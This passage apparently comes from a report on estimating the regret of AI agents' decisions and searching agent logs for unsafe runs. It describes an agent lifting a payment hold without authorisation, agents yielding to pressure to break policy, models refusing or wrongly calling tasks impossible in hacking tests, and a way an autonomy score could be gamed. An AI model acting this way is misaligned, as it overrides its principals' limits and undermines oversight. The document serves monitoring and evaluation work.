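The closest match to the invoice example is research on when a model should hand a decision to an expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) defines the benefit of handing over as the model's expected loss minus both the expert's expected loss and the cost of asking. The regret from choosing wrongly between acting and asking is the absolute value of that benefit. At a 5% chance of fraud, the regret from paying when the agent should have asked is $600 − $0 − $30 = $570. At 0.1%, the regret from asking when it should have paid is $18. This definition covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out effects on later steps. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a series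 of such decisions and compares them with the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) uses a similar term, "downstream-decision regret", differently, to mean what a bettor loses by relying on an agent's inconsistent probabilities. That loss falls on someone who uses the agent's output, and it can appear quickly.

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose an index for deciding when an agent should hand over to a person. It rises when the agent repeats its prompts and when users respond slowly, refuse or give up. In their example, an elderly person takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5. The index is about 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, close to the threshold of 0.6 for more cautious behaviour. The index is practical because these signals come from ordinary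 logs. But it measures friction with the user and doesn't compare the results of two actions, so it would stay low if a clerk instantly approved every fraudulent invoice.

### Objections to measuring regret

Some harms are hard to express in the same units. Li and colleagues need a single score between 0 and 1 for each task, so someone has to decide how much a privacy breach counts against a saving of $30. Sometimes a rough answer is enough. Suppose that paying the fraudulent invoice would also reveal employees' personal data. At a 0.1% chance of fraud, paying remains better only if the company considers the leak less serious than losing $18,000, so it can decide without putting an exact dollar value on the leak. If people can't agree on whether the leak is worse than losing $18,000, the company should report the money and the privacy breach separately.

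For severe harm, limiting the risk may be better than trading it off against gains. Suppose the invoice is for $1.2 million, the discount is $24,000, and asking would take too long to get the discount. At a 1% chance of fraud, paying is worth $11,760 on average, while asking costs $30, so paying has the lower expected regret. But if losing $1.2 million would bankrupt the company, it could not make up the loss with later discounts, and taking that risk once a month for five years would give it a 45% chance of bankruptcy.

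The choice of comparator can make caution look like a mistake. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) compares agents to a strategy that always takes the highest expected reward and ignores the risk of running out of resources. Agents with small budgets fell further below this standard because they were trying not to run out early.

Some recent work uses limits instead. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, tests a rule that requires the probability of harm to be at most 25% and the task success rate to be at least 37%. The rule includes a minimum success rate because an agent that did nothing could easily meet the limit on harm. The method applies statistical margins to both figures and treats unknown results as unfavourable. A 25% chance of harm would be far too high for payments, but a company could use the same kind of rule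 with a stricter limit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) lets the user choose an acceptable level of risk for whole runs.

Setting a limit still requires someone to estimate the probability of harm, which is especially difficult for rare events, and a limit of zero would stop the agent from making any payments. A company can combine the two approaches by first ruling out actions that exceed the limit, then measuring regret among the rest against a comparator that obeys the same limit. It should also count breaches separately, so that a year of small savings doesn't offset a breach in the total.

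A third objection is that the losses may fall on someone other than the company. Suppose the agent could delay a payment to a small supplier by a month, which would earn the company $50 in interest but cost the supplier $400 in borrowing. Paying on time has a regret of $50 if we count only the company's money, but delaying has a regret of $350 if we also count the supplier's loss. Asking what an informed principal would have endorsed doesn't solve this, because the company might endorse the delay.

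The same problem can arise between agents. In their repeated games, Park and colleagues calculated each player's regret from that player's own payoffs. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Two agents that always betray each other have zero standard regret. Reporting the effects on each party separately would reveal their shared loss, but the company would still have to decide how much weight to give other people's losses.

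## Estimating regret from logged data

A log doesn't contain the comparator's outcome, so the hypothetical company has to estimate regret. It can start by looking for signs that an action was unwanted, but it needs statistics or experiments to estimate the outcomes that never happened.

### Signs of regret

The easiest sign to find is a reversal, a later action that undoes or repairs an earlier one. If a clerk restores a supplier's old address two days after the agent changed it, the change was probably wrong. But the supplier may have cancelled its move, in which case the change was right at the time. Reversals also miss some of the worst mistakes, such as a payment to a thief, because those mistakes can't be undone.

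A later fix to the same file may be unrelated to the agent's change. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied 4,505 pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents had made and open-source projects had merged (accepted). They searched the 30 days after each merge for a fix that touched at least one of the same files, and found one for 22.9% of the pull requests. They then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each fix corrected the specific change, and only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that did. Counting every fix to the same files would have overstated the rate about fivefold. The search could also have missed repairs, such as a fix in a different file.

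Some repair is normal, so a repair rate means little without a baseline. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's over the same period. The coding agent that made the original pull request also opened about 70% of the verified fixes to agents' work, so a company should search its agent's later actions for repairs as well as its employees' edits.

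Complaints depend on who loses. A supplier that the agent underpaid will probably complain, while one that it overpaid may keep quiet.

A later reviewer can find mistakes that nobody complained about, but knowing the outcome may bias her judgement. She'll find more mistakes where she looks harder, so if she reads only the runs that led to complaints, the others will seem better than they are. She should also read a random sample of the rest.

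Different signs of regret can also conflict. According to *Will It Survive?* (2026), Kraishan found that no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than people's code, but that projects reverted pull requests by one agent, Devin, more often.

### Regret at each risk level

In this example, which uses invented figures, the company's clerks accepted 9,600 of the agent's proposals in the first month. The company later investigated signs of regret and counted an action as regretted if not taking it would have turned out better.

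| Risk level | Accepted | Later regretted | Rate | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,840 | 39 | 0.5% | $5 | $195 |
| Medium | 1,620 | 48 | 3.0% | $200 | $9,600 |
| High | 140 | 14 | 10% | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| All | 9,600 | 101 | 1.1% | $790 | $79,795 |

High-risk actions make up 1.5% of the accepted actions but cause 88% of the losses.

The high-risk rate is also the least certain. With 14 regretted actions out of 140, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 16%. At $5,000 per regretted action, that is a loss of between $42,000 and $113,000 per 140 actions.

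If the company had regretted none of the 140 actions, the true rate might still be above zero. If the chance of regret is p, the chance of seeing none in 140 independent actions is (1 − p)¹⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 2.1%, so 2.1% is the upper bound. At an average loss of $5,000 per regretted action, the upper bound on expected loss would be $105 per action.

Like the interval for the acceptance rate, these bounds are too narrow if actions in the same run tend to go wrong together. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much this can matter in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, which examines how long 854,139 lines of code by agents and people lasted before someone modified them. When they treated every line as independent, they found that Devin's code was modified sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses across projects, but they found this in only 3 when they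 allowed for lines in the same project changing together. That was no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Only 8 of the 14 regretted high-risk actions had been discovered by day 30. A report written then would have put the rate at 5.7%, little more than half the final figure. The most recent weeks in such a report will nearly always look better than they were because their problems have had less time to appear.

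One solution is to leave out recent actions. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues excluded pull requests merged less than 30 days before the end of the study's data. This removed about a third of the agents' pull requests, including 67 of the 130 by Claude Code. Half the fixes that appeared within 30 days came in the first week, but a 30-day study can't show how many came later.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which they also used, makes use of recent cases for as long as someone has observed them. Suppose the company has watched 50 payments for 60 days and 50 newer ones for 30 days. In their first 30 days, 3 from each group go wrong. Of the 47 older payments that are left, another 3 go wrong in the next 30 days. The chance that a payment gets through 60 days without a problem is then

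94/100 × 44/47 = 88%

The estimated regret rate is therefore 12%, whereas dividing the 9 known problems by 100 payments would give 9%. The method assumes that the newer payments will have gone wrong at the same rate as the older ones by the time they are as old. This might not be true if the company has since changed the agent.

### Refused actions have no outcome

Clerks refused 60 high-risk proposals in the first month, and the log can't show what would have happened if they had accepted them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it from his work helping a company that made small loans. The company could see whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the application. It could therefore test a model on applications where the model was stricter than the officers,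 but not on those where it was more lenient.

The payments company is in the same position. Suppose a stricter rule would have refused 30 of the 140 accepted actions, including 9 of the 14 regretted ones. The company knows that this rule would have prevented 9 mistakes and blocked 21 sound actions. If a more lenient rule had also accepted 20 of the 60 refused proposals, between 14 and 34 of the 160 accepted actions (9% to 21%) would have been regretted, depending on how many of the 20 were bad.

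D’Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that can narrow such a range by combining data from a randomised trial of two human review processes. The method assumes that a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. The Harrow payment breaks this assumption, because lifting the hold let through a different bill.

Refused proposals may not have turned out like similar accepted ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, acceptance can't depend on how the case would have turned out, and every kind of case needs a real chance of acceptance. A clerk who refuses a payment after a suspicious phone call breaks the first condition if nobody logs the call. Ignoring such hidden factors leads to misleading evaluations, according to *Robust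 Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). The second condition often fails too, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because people never accept cases that are obviously bad.

It is no safer to assume that every refused proposal was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and found that some rejections were due to agent failures, while others were due to the project's workflow or had no documented reason.

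A better approach is to re-examine a random sample of refusals. US states do this with unemployment benefits, as described in the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state takes random samples of paid and denied claims, including 150 of each of three types of denial. Investigators verify the facts and reconstruct the decision, and the program weights the results to represent all claims. For denied claims, investigators check only the issue that led to the denial, so finding that the denial was wrong doesn't prove that the person was owed money. The program was still sampling both payments and denials in 2025, according to Department of Labor guidance.

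The payments company could pick 20 of its 60 high-risk refusals at random and have someone check them with the suppliers. If 5 of the refused payments prove sound (an invented figure), about 15 of the 60 probably were, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 27. If refusing each sound payment cost the company a $240 discount, the regret is about $3,600. The reviewer can confirm that an invoice was genuine but can't determine every consequence of paying it.

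### Weighting decisions by their propensity

If the system sometimes chooses at random, the company can use the log to estimate how well a different rule would have worked. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 changes to supplier records, each of which a clerk could easily undo. For each change, the harness randomly decides whether the agent acts immediately or asks a clerk first, and it logs the probability it used. The agent is made to ask more often in unfamiliar cases. The losses include the clerk's time and any mistakes.

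| Case | Choice | Propensity | Number | Average loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Act | 0.95 | 760 | $1 | 1.05 |
| Routine | Ask | 0.05 | 40 | $2 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar | Act | 0.5 | 100 | $20 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | Ask | 0.5 | 100 | $4 | 2 |

The raw averages favour acting:

- Acting: (760 × $1 + 100 × $20) / 860 = $3.21
- Asking: (40 × $2 + 100 × $4) / 140 = $3.43

This comparison is biased against asking, because unfamiliar cases made up 71% of the cases in which the agent asked but only 12% of those in which it acted.

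Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each logged loss by the probability of the choice that led to it. The harness asked in only 1 routine case out of 20, so each of those 40 cases counts 20 times and together they represent all 800 routine cases. For a policy π, meaning a rule that makes choice a in case x with probability π(a|x), the estimated average loss is

V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] ℓᵢ

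Here n is the number of cases, p is the propensity and ℓᵢ is the loss in case i. The estimate is right on average because the propensities cancel. In case x, the system makes choice a with probability p(a|x), so the expected weighted loss is

Σₐ p(a|x) × [π(a|x) / p(a|x)] × ℓ(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) ℓ(x, a)

The right-hand side is the loss that policy π would have caused in that case. For the 1,000 record changes, the estimates are:

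- Always act: (760 × $1 / 0.95 + 100 × $20 / 0.5) / 1,000 = $4.80
- Always ask: (40 × $2 / 0.05 + 100 × $4 / 0.5) / 1,000 = $2.40
- Logged policy: (760 × $1 + 40 × $2 + 100 × $20 + 100 × $4) / 1,000 = $3.24
- Act only in routine cases: (760 × $1 / 0.95 + 100 × $4 / 0.5) / 1,000 = $1.60

Always asking costs half as much as always acting, even though the raw averages made asking look more expensive. The logged policy's regret is $0.84 per change compared with always asking and $1.64 compared with acting only in routine cases.

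Large weights can make the estimates unstable. If one of the 40 routine requests had led to a loss of $100 instead of $2, the estimate for always asking would have risen from $2.40 to $4.36. Analysts often limit the weights, which is called clipping, but this introduces another error. A limit of 15 would reduce the original estimate to $2.00, because the 40 requests would then represent only 600 routine cases.

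*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied weighting to the logs of a deployed health coach. The researchers had to estimate the propensities. Because many ratings were missing, they also modelled how likely users were to leave one. They clipped weights above 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights. They evaluated each turn separately and made no claim about a policy's long-term value.

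### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to build a model that predicts the loss from each choice, but its predictions may be wrong. Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] (ℓᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }

Here m(x, a) is the predicted loss. Suppose a crude model predicts that asking always costs $3, when it really costs $2 in routine cases and $4 in unfamiliar ones. The average correction is

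[40 × 20 × (−$1) + 100 × 2 × $1] / 1,000 = −$0.60

The estimate for always asking is therefore $3.00 − $0.60 = $2.40, which is correct even though the model is wrong.

Suppose the log wrongly gives the propensity of asking in routine cases as 0.10. Ordinary weighting would then give an estimate of $1.60. If the model correctly predicts $2 and $4, there are no errors to correct, and the doubly robust estimate is still $2.40. As *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains, the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and with the crude model and the wrong propensity it would be $2.80.

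A good model also makes the estimate more stable by removing the variation in losses that it can predict. The model wouldn't help with the $100 loss if nothing about that case suggested it was unusual.

### When weighting doesn't work

The log has to contain examples of each choice in each kind of case, a condition known as overlap. If the harness had never asked in routine cases, the company could not estimate the loss from asking in them by weighting the logged cases. It could still use a model's predictions, but it would have no data to check them against.

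Estimating unlogged propensities afterwards can also bias the results. The system asked in 40 of 800 routine cases, so the company could estimate a propensity of 5%. But if the model itself decided when to ask, and did so whenever the wording of a request seemed odd, the 40 cases would be riskier than the other 760. Treating them as typical would then overstate the loss from asking in routine cases.

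Using the probability of the model's exact output doesn't help much. *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models from old data, notes that the probabilities of long outputs can become vanishingly small and their ratios highly unstable. For example, if one model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.90 and another gives each 0.95, the output's weight is (0.95/0.90)²⁰⁰, or about 50,000. A single logged response could then determine the whole estimate, which is another reason to let the harness make the random choice.

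Some methods avoid propensities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on logged runs to predict how a different agent would behave, so the results depend on how realistic the simulator is. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating new text is often cheap but grading it is expensive, and uses a small set of trusted grades to adjust an automated judge's scores. The policies can still be ranked in the wrong order if, for instance, the judge overrates flattering answers, so the paper recommends an audit before high-stakes decisions.

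The company should not randomise irreversible actions to improve its data. Sending a random 5% of refused payments would produce the missing outcomes, but it would also send money to accounts that a clerk had reason to distrust. The company can safely randomise who approves a payment, as it does when it sends some requests to the finance manager, and learn whether she decides better than the clerks.

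### Replaying a decision in a copy

The company can try an irreversible action in a copy of the payment system without sending any money. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes how to do this in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always produce the same results. The software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every result matches the original exactly. It then substitutes a different action and lets the same model continue until it finishes or runs out of steps.

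The software also needs to replay the original action, because the model may continue differently the second time. *ReplayRCA* calls this a placebo. For the Harrow run, the company could replay step 18 twenty times with the agent lifting the hold and twenty times with it asking the finance manager. If the disputed £9,600 bill goes out in 18 of the placebo runs and 1 of the others (invented figures), the estimated regret is

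(18/20 − 1/20) × £9,600 = £8,160

minus the cost of asking. Without the placebo, the company might blame step 18 for a loss that usually doesn't follow from it.

One replay of each action isn't enough to estimate regret. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train coding agents, gives an example in which an agent's fix failed a test because of a typo in an error message. An alternative edit at the same step used the right wording and passed. That one replay can't show whether the alternative was a better approach or just happened to avoid the typo.

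Replaying every decision would be expensive. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses a model to predict the effect of every decision, replays a random few, and uses the errors it finds to correct the predictions. This works like doubly robust estimation. If the model predicts that asking would have saved an average of $10 per decision across 1,000 decisions, and 50 random replays show that its predictions are $3 too high on average, the corrected average saving is $7. The researchers fix the predictions before seeing the replay results, so the results can't influence them.

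*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses replay to compare choices such as acting, gathering more evidence, asking the user and handing over to a person. It scores each choice separately on success, interaction cost and critical errors. This would let a company reject choices that cause critical errors before comparing the interaction costs of the rest.

Replay measures how well an alternative works if the same agent carries on afterwards. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) instead calculates how much a decision adds to the expected cost if every later decision is optimal. This was possible because its test, which included choosing a supplier, followed a model with known costs and probabilities. The two measures can differ. For example, asking the finance manager might be the best choice at step 18, but replay would show little benefit if the agent usually ignored her answer.

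The main weakness of replay is that the copy leaves out much of the world. The copy can include the supplier database, but someone has to guess how the finance manager would have answered or whether a supplier would have stopped deliveries. Weighting uses real outcomes, so it is better suited to frequent, reversible actions where the company can randomise the choice. Replay is more useful for rare or irreversible actions whose main effects happen inside software the company can copy.

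### Merge and revert rates in one company

Few companies have logged propensities or can replay their agents' work, so most field evidence comes from simpler measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

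The merge rate, or the share of pull requests accepted, fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, became a smaller share of all pull requests. The researchers estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

They also checked whether developers had to fix AI-written code afterwards. The author of an AI-labelled pull request was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code in the week after merging it. But they were also about five points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests they were busier in general rather than repairing AI mistakes.

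These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but they are only weak evidence about regret. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so merging no longer meant the same thing. Less human review may also have left some faults unnoticed, and unnoticed faults don't lead to reverts. The count of reverts doesn't show whether AI wrote the code that developers removed. He and colleagues also warn that the company may have used AI for safer changes, and that merge and revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

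The open-source results from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues are less favourable to agents, but the two studies measure different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with other people's and verified each fix, while the study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer and couldn't link a fix to a specific change.

### Widening and narrowing an agent's permission

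It might seem natural to let the agent act without approval at any risk level where the regret rate is low. But the company regretted 39 low-risk actions even though clerks had approved them, so removing approval wouldn't change those losses. It would let through the actions that clerks now refuse. The company should therefore compare the losses that approval prevents with the cost of approval:

| Risk level | Refused | Loss if all were bad | Estimated loss | Cost of approval |
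|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | $800 | Not needed | $4,000 |
| Medium | 180 | $36,000 | $21,600 | $3,600 |
| High | 60 | $300,000 | $225,000 | $6,000 |

The table uses the average losses from the regretted actions to estimate what the bad proposals would have caused, and approval costs of $0.50, $2 and $30 per proposal. The medium-risk estimate is based on 60% of a random sample of refused proposals being bad, and the high-risk estimate on the sample in which 15 out of 20 were. These figures are invented. A real calculation should also add the losses that clerks prevented by correcting proposals and subtract the benefits lost when they refused sound ones.

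The company should widen the agent's permission if approval costs more than the losses it prevents, even at the pessimistic end of the estimate, and if no single action could cause a loss above the company's limit. The low-risk level passes easily, since even if all 160 refused proposals were bad, approval would have prevented only $800 of losses at a cost of $4,000. The company should still send a random 5% of low-risk actions to a clerk and log that probability, because otherwise it would have no new refusals to learn from.

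Approval is generally worth keeping at the medium risk level. But the company can make an exception for routine record changes, because their weighted estimated cost is $1 for acting and $2 for asking.

At the high risk level, the company should narrow the agent's permissions, because approved actions still lost $70,000. It could require a second approval for each of the 140 approved actions. At $30 each, this would cost $4,200, which is less than the average loss of $5,000, so preventing one such loss would cover it.

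The company should be slow to expand what the agent may do without approval, because serious mistakes are rare and take time to appear. To show with 95% confidence that the regret rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 actions with no regret, and it has to wait until any problems would have come to light. It should restrict the agent quickly, since a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary wastes only some of its clerks' time. For example, if the agent lifts a hold without permission, the company can require approval for hold changes that day and investigate afterwards.

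AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design with similar principles. An agent gains permissions only if its score stays above a threshold throughout a window of 50 actions, but loses them immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum. The threshold for gaining a level is five points above the one for losing it, so small changes in the score don't keep switching the agent's permissions on and off.

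The article presents no evidence that the design reduces losses. Its window of 50 actions is also short. Even if all 50 turned out well, the true regret rate could be as high as 5.8%, which is an average loss of $290 per action at the company's average high-risk loss. The design also caps the safety score based on how often operators reject the agent's proposals, so the agent could seem safer if operators stopped paying attention.

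AWS tests each new version of an agent before release, but new agents start with the lowest permissions regardless of test results. The payments company could apply the same caution to a major update. If the company replaces the model, the agent's record at the high risk level comes from the old model, so the company should restart the count of 300.

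## Searching large sets of records for unsafe behaviour

Complaints and reversals lead a reviewer only to runs that someone has already noticed, so she will miss a run in which the agent lifted a hold, as it did with Harrow, but happened to cause no loss. To find such runs, the hypothetical company has to search records that nobody has complained about, nearly all of which will be harmless.

### Writing down what counts as unsafe

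Two readers may answer "Did the agent do anything unsafe?" differently, so a search needs a more precise question. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a broad question, reading some transcripts, and then narrowing the question into a rubric, meaning a written list of conditions. For the payments agent, a rubric might count a run as unsafe if the agent changed a hold without an instruction from someone authorised to give it.

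Borderline cases come up quickly. If the software blocked the change, the company may still want to know about the attempt but should count it separately from completed changes. If the finance manager gave permission by phone, the transcript will look the same as one from an unsafe run. Kirgis and colleagues stress that the log must contain whatever the rubric refers to, such as the agent's full instructions.

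One of their own rubrics, for customer service agents, counts a run only if the written policy forbids what the user wants, the user presses for an exception, and the agent then grants it. A run where the agent breaks the policy without pressure doesn't count, because the rubric is meant to measure how easily users can persuade the agent.

The purpose of the search determines which errors matter most. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of looking for coding agents that delete databases. Deletions are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so reviewers can quickly dismiss false alarms, and the search should miss as few deletions as possible. Someone studying how a common behaviour affects success has to control both false alarms and misses, since either could bias the result.

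### Choosing which runs to read

Suppose the company has records of 100,000 runs, of which 20 are unsafe (invented figures). A random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including any particular unsafe run. The chance that it includes none of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that it includes at least one is only about 18%. To raise that to 95%, the company would have to read about 13,900 runs.

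Finding no unsafe runs in a random sample is also weak evidence of safety. If a sample of 1,000 runs contains none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 300 unsafe runs in 100,000. But a random sample represents the whole set, and it can reveal kinds of unsafe behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

A risk-weighted sample takes more runs from groups where unsafe behaviour seems more likely. Suppose the agent changed a hold, a permission or a bank account in 5,000 of the runs, including 16 of the 20 unsafe ones. If the company reads 800 of those 5,000 and 200 of the other 95,000, its chance of finding at least one unsafe run rises to 94%. If it has guessed wrong and all 20 are in the larger group, the chance falls to 4%. To estimate a rate for the whole set, the company has to weight the results, as it did with propensities. Each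 run it reads from the risky group represents 6.25 runs, and each run from the larger group represents 475.

To find runs worth reviewing, Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling those that hit a limit or produced errors, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which might mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut. They also recommend sampling transcripts of different lengths.

A keyword search can cover every run with very little computation, but it finds only the wording that someone anticipated. When Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few cases. Reading the transcripts by hand showed that models also refused in other words, and that the wording varied especially between model generations. To find actions, the company can search the tool calls instead of the text. A search for every change to a hold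 would find the Harrow run whatever the agent wrote about it, but it would also return every authorised change.

### What the base rate does to a model's flags

A language model can read all 100,000 transcripts. If it catches 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, it returns 18 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Safe runs outnumber unsafe ones by about 5,000 to 1, so even a fairly accurate model like this one flags far more safe runs than unsafe ones.

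A second stage can examine just the flagged runs, perhaps with a more capable model, a stricter rubric and access to other records. The table below assumes that this stage keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, and that a person then spends 20 minutes reviewing each remaining flag.

| Search | Real cases | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed | Hours of human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
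| One model | 18 | 1,000 | 2 | 339 |
| Same model, then second stage | 16 | 50 | 4 | 22 |
| Lenient model, then second stage | 18 | 250 | 2 | 89 |

Adding the second stage cuts the human work by more than 90% but misses two more unsafe runs. In the last row, the company has loosened the first model's rubric so that it catches 99% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. That search misses no more cases than the single model does and takes about a quarter of the reading time. For rare, serious behaviour, the company should therefore set the first stage to flag runs readily and use later stages to remove the false alarms.

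These figures hold only if the second stage doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If most false alarms are actions that the manager approved by email, a second model that reads the same transcript will flag them again. Searching the manager's email would clear them. If the second stage kept half of the first model's 1,000 false alarms instead of 5%, people would still have more than 500 runs to read.

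People who read the remaining flags may become careless, as clerks who approve payments can. According to Dubois and colleagues, models also sometimes claim that a transcript contains something that isn't there. Requiring the model to cite the passages behind each flag lets a person check it quickly.

### Estimating how much the search missed

People also need to read some unflagged runs to estimate how many unsafe ones the model missed. But if only 2 unsafe runs remain among about 99,000, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly contain neither. After finding none in the sample, the company could conclude only that probably fewer than about 600 remain. It learns more by concentrating on unflagged runs that contain risky actions or that the model was unsure about.

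The company can also plant known cases. If it adds 50 unsafe transcripts to the search and the model flags 45, the model's catch rate is about 90%, and the 18 confirmed cases suggest a total of 20. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, and that uncertainty alone puts the total between about 19 and 23. As with the seeded payment requests, the estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones, which is less likely if the company wrote them with its rubric in mind.

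The company can also compare two separate searches, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 16 confirmed cases, another finds 12, and 10 appear in both. The first search found 10 of the second's 12 cases, so its catch rate seems to be 10/12, and the estimated total is

16 × 12 / 10 = 19.2

Together the two searches found 18 cases, so they probably missed about one. That estimate will be too low if both searches overlook the same kind of case, so two copies of the same model with the same rubric would be a poor choice.

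### A UK study of 6,390 transcripts

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used several of these methods together to review transcripts from its own hacking tests. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The institute was looking mainly for faults that made its test results unreliable, but a search for unsafe actions could use the same methods.

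Researchers began by reading failed runs from ten of the tasks and saw that some models refused to do the work, while others eventually gave up and wrote long explanations of why they couldn't continue. They then counted messages and found that about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. It usually entered the refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A keyword search found the same stock refusal in 30% of this model's transcripts and 10% of another's.

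Models used more varied language when they gave up, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 check for statements that the task was impossible, among others. They found it more reliable when reading one message at a time than a whole transcript. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models made such statements in 20% to 60% of their messages, while the two newest models almost never did.

Given these results, the institute couldn't say whether one model was capable of tasks it had never really attempted. The evidence about refusals is strong because reading, counts and keywords all agree. The figures for giving up are less certain because the researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's answers and didn't measure its error rate. GPT-4.1 also wasn't given the other models' private reasoning or tool calls, which would be a serious omission in a search for unsafe actions.

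Cost limits this approach too. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that price, checking 100,000 of the same length would cost about £33,000 per statement.

### How accurately models read transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could find faulty tasks among the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. A task might be faulty because its answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example. Each model read failed runs along with the policy and the answer key. The researchers also checked all 50 tasks by hand, and they judged 25 to be faulty.

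| Reader | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks caught | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Both models caught nearly all the faulty tasks, but GPT-5 also flagged 48% of the sound ones. At that rate, it would raise about 48,000 false alarms in the company's 100,000 runs. The company's rate might be much lower, because judging whether an answer key is wrong is probably harder than judging whether an agent had permission to lift a hold. The company would still have to measure the rate on its own records, since the share of GPT-5's flags that were correct was as high as two-thirds only because half the tasks were faulty.

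The human labels aren't perfect either. The researchers checked the tasks after the models had produced a first set of labels, and those labels may have influenced their judgement. A separate team at Amazon reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the researchers on 41.

Kirgis and colleagues then removed the faulty tasks and recalculated the scores of 13 models. The average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the models' ability by about half. This is a little overstated, because the models had almost never passed the removed tasks (about 1.6% on average, by the same measure), and removing the half of a test on which nearly every model scores zero will roughly double the average. The result shows that the old scores were misleading, but not that the models would have solved corrected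 versions of the tasks.

Their search for agents that gave in to persuasion is closer to a safety review. It covered 13 of the remaining tasks, in which the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, a difference not reflected in their similar overall scores.

Dubois and colleagues report much better accuracy for a model that looked for refusals. It achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The paper gives two different names for the model, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which one achieved this. F1 also depends on how common the cases are, and refusals were fairly common in these tests. The company's first model, which catches 90% of unsafe runs,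 would score about 0.94 on equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, but 0.03 on the full 100,000 runs.

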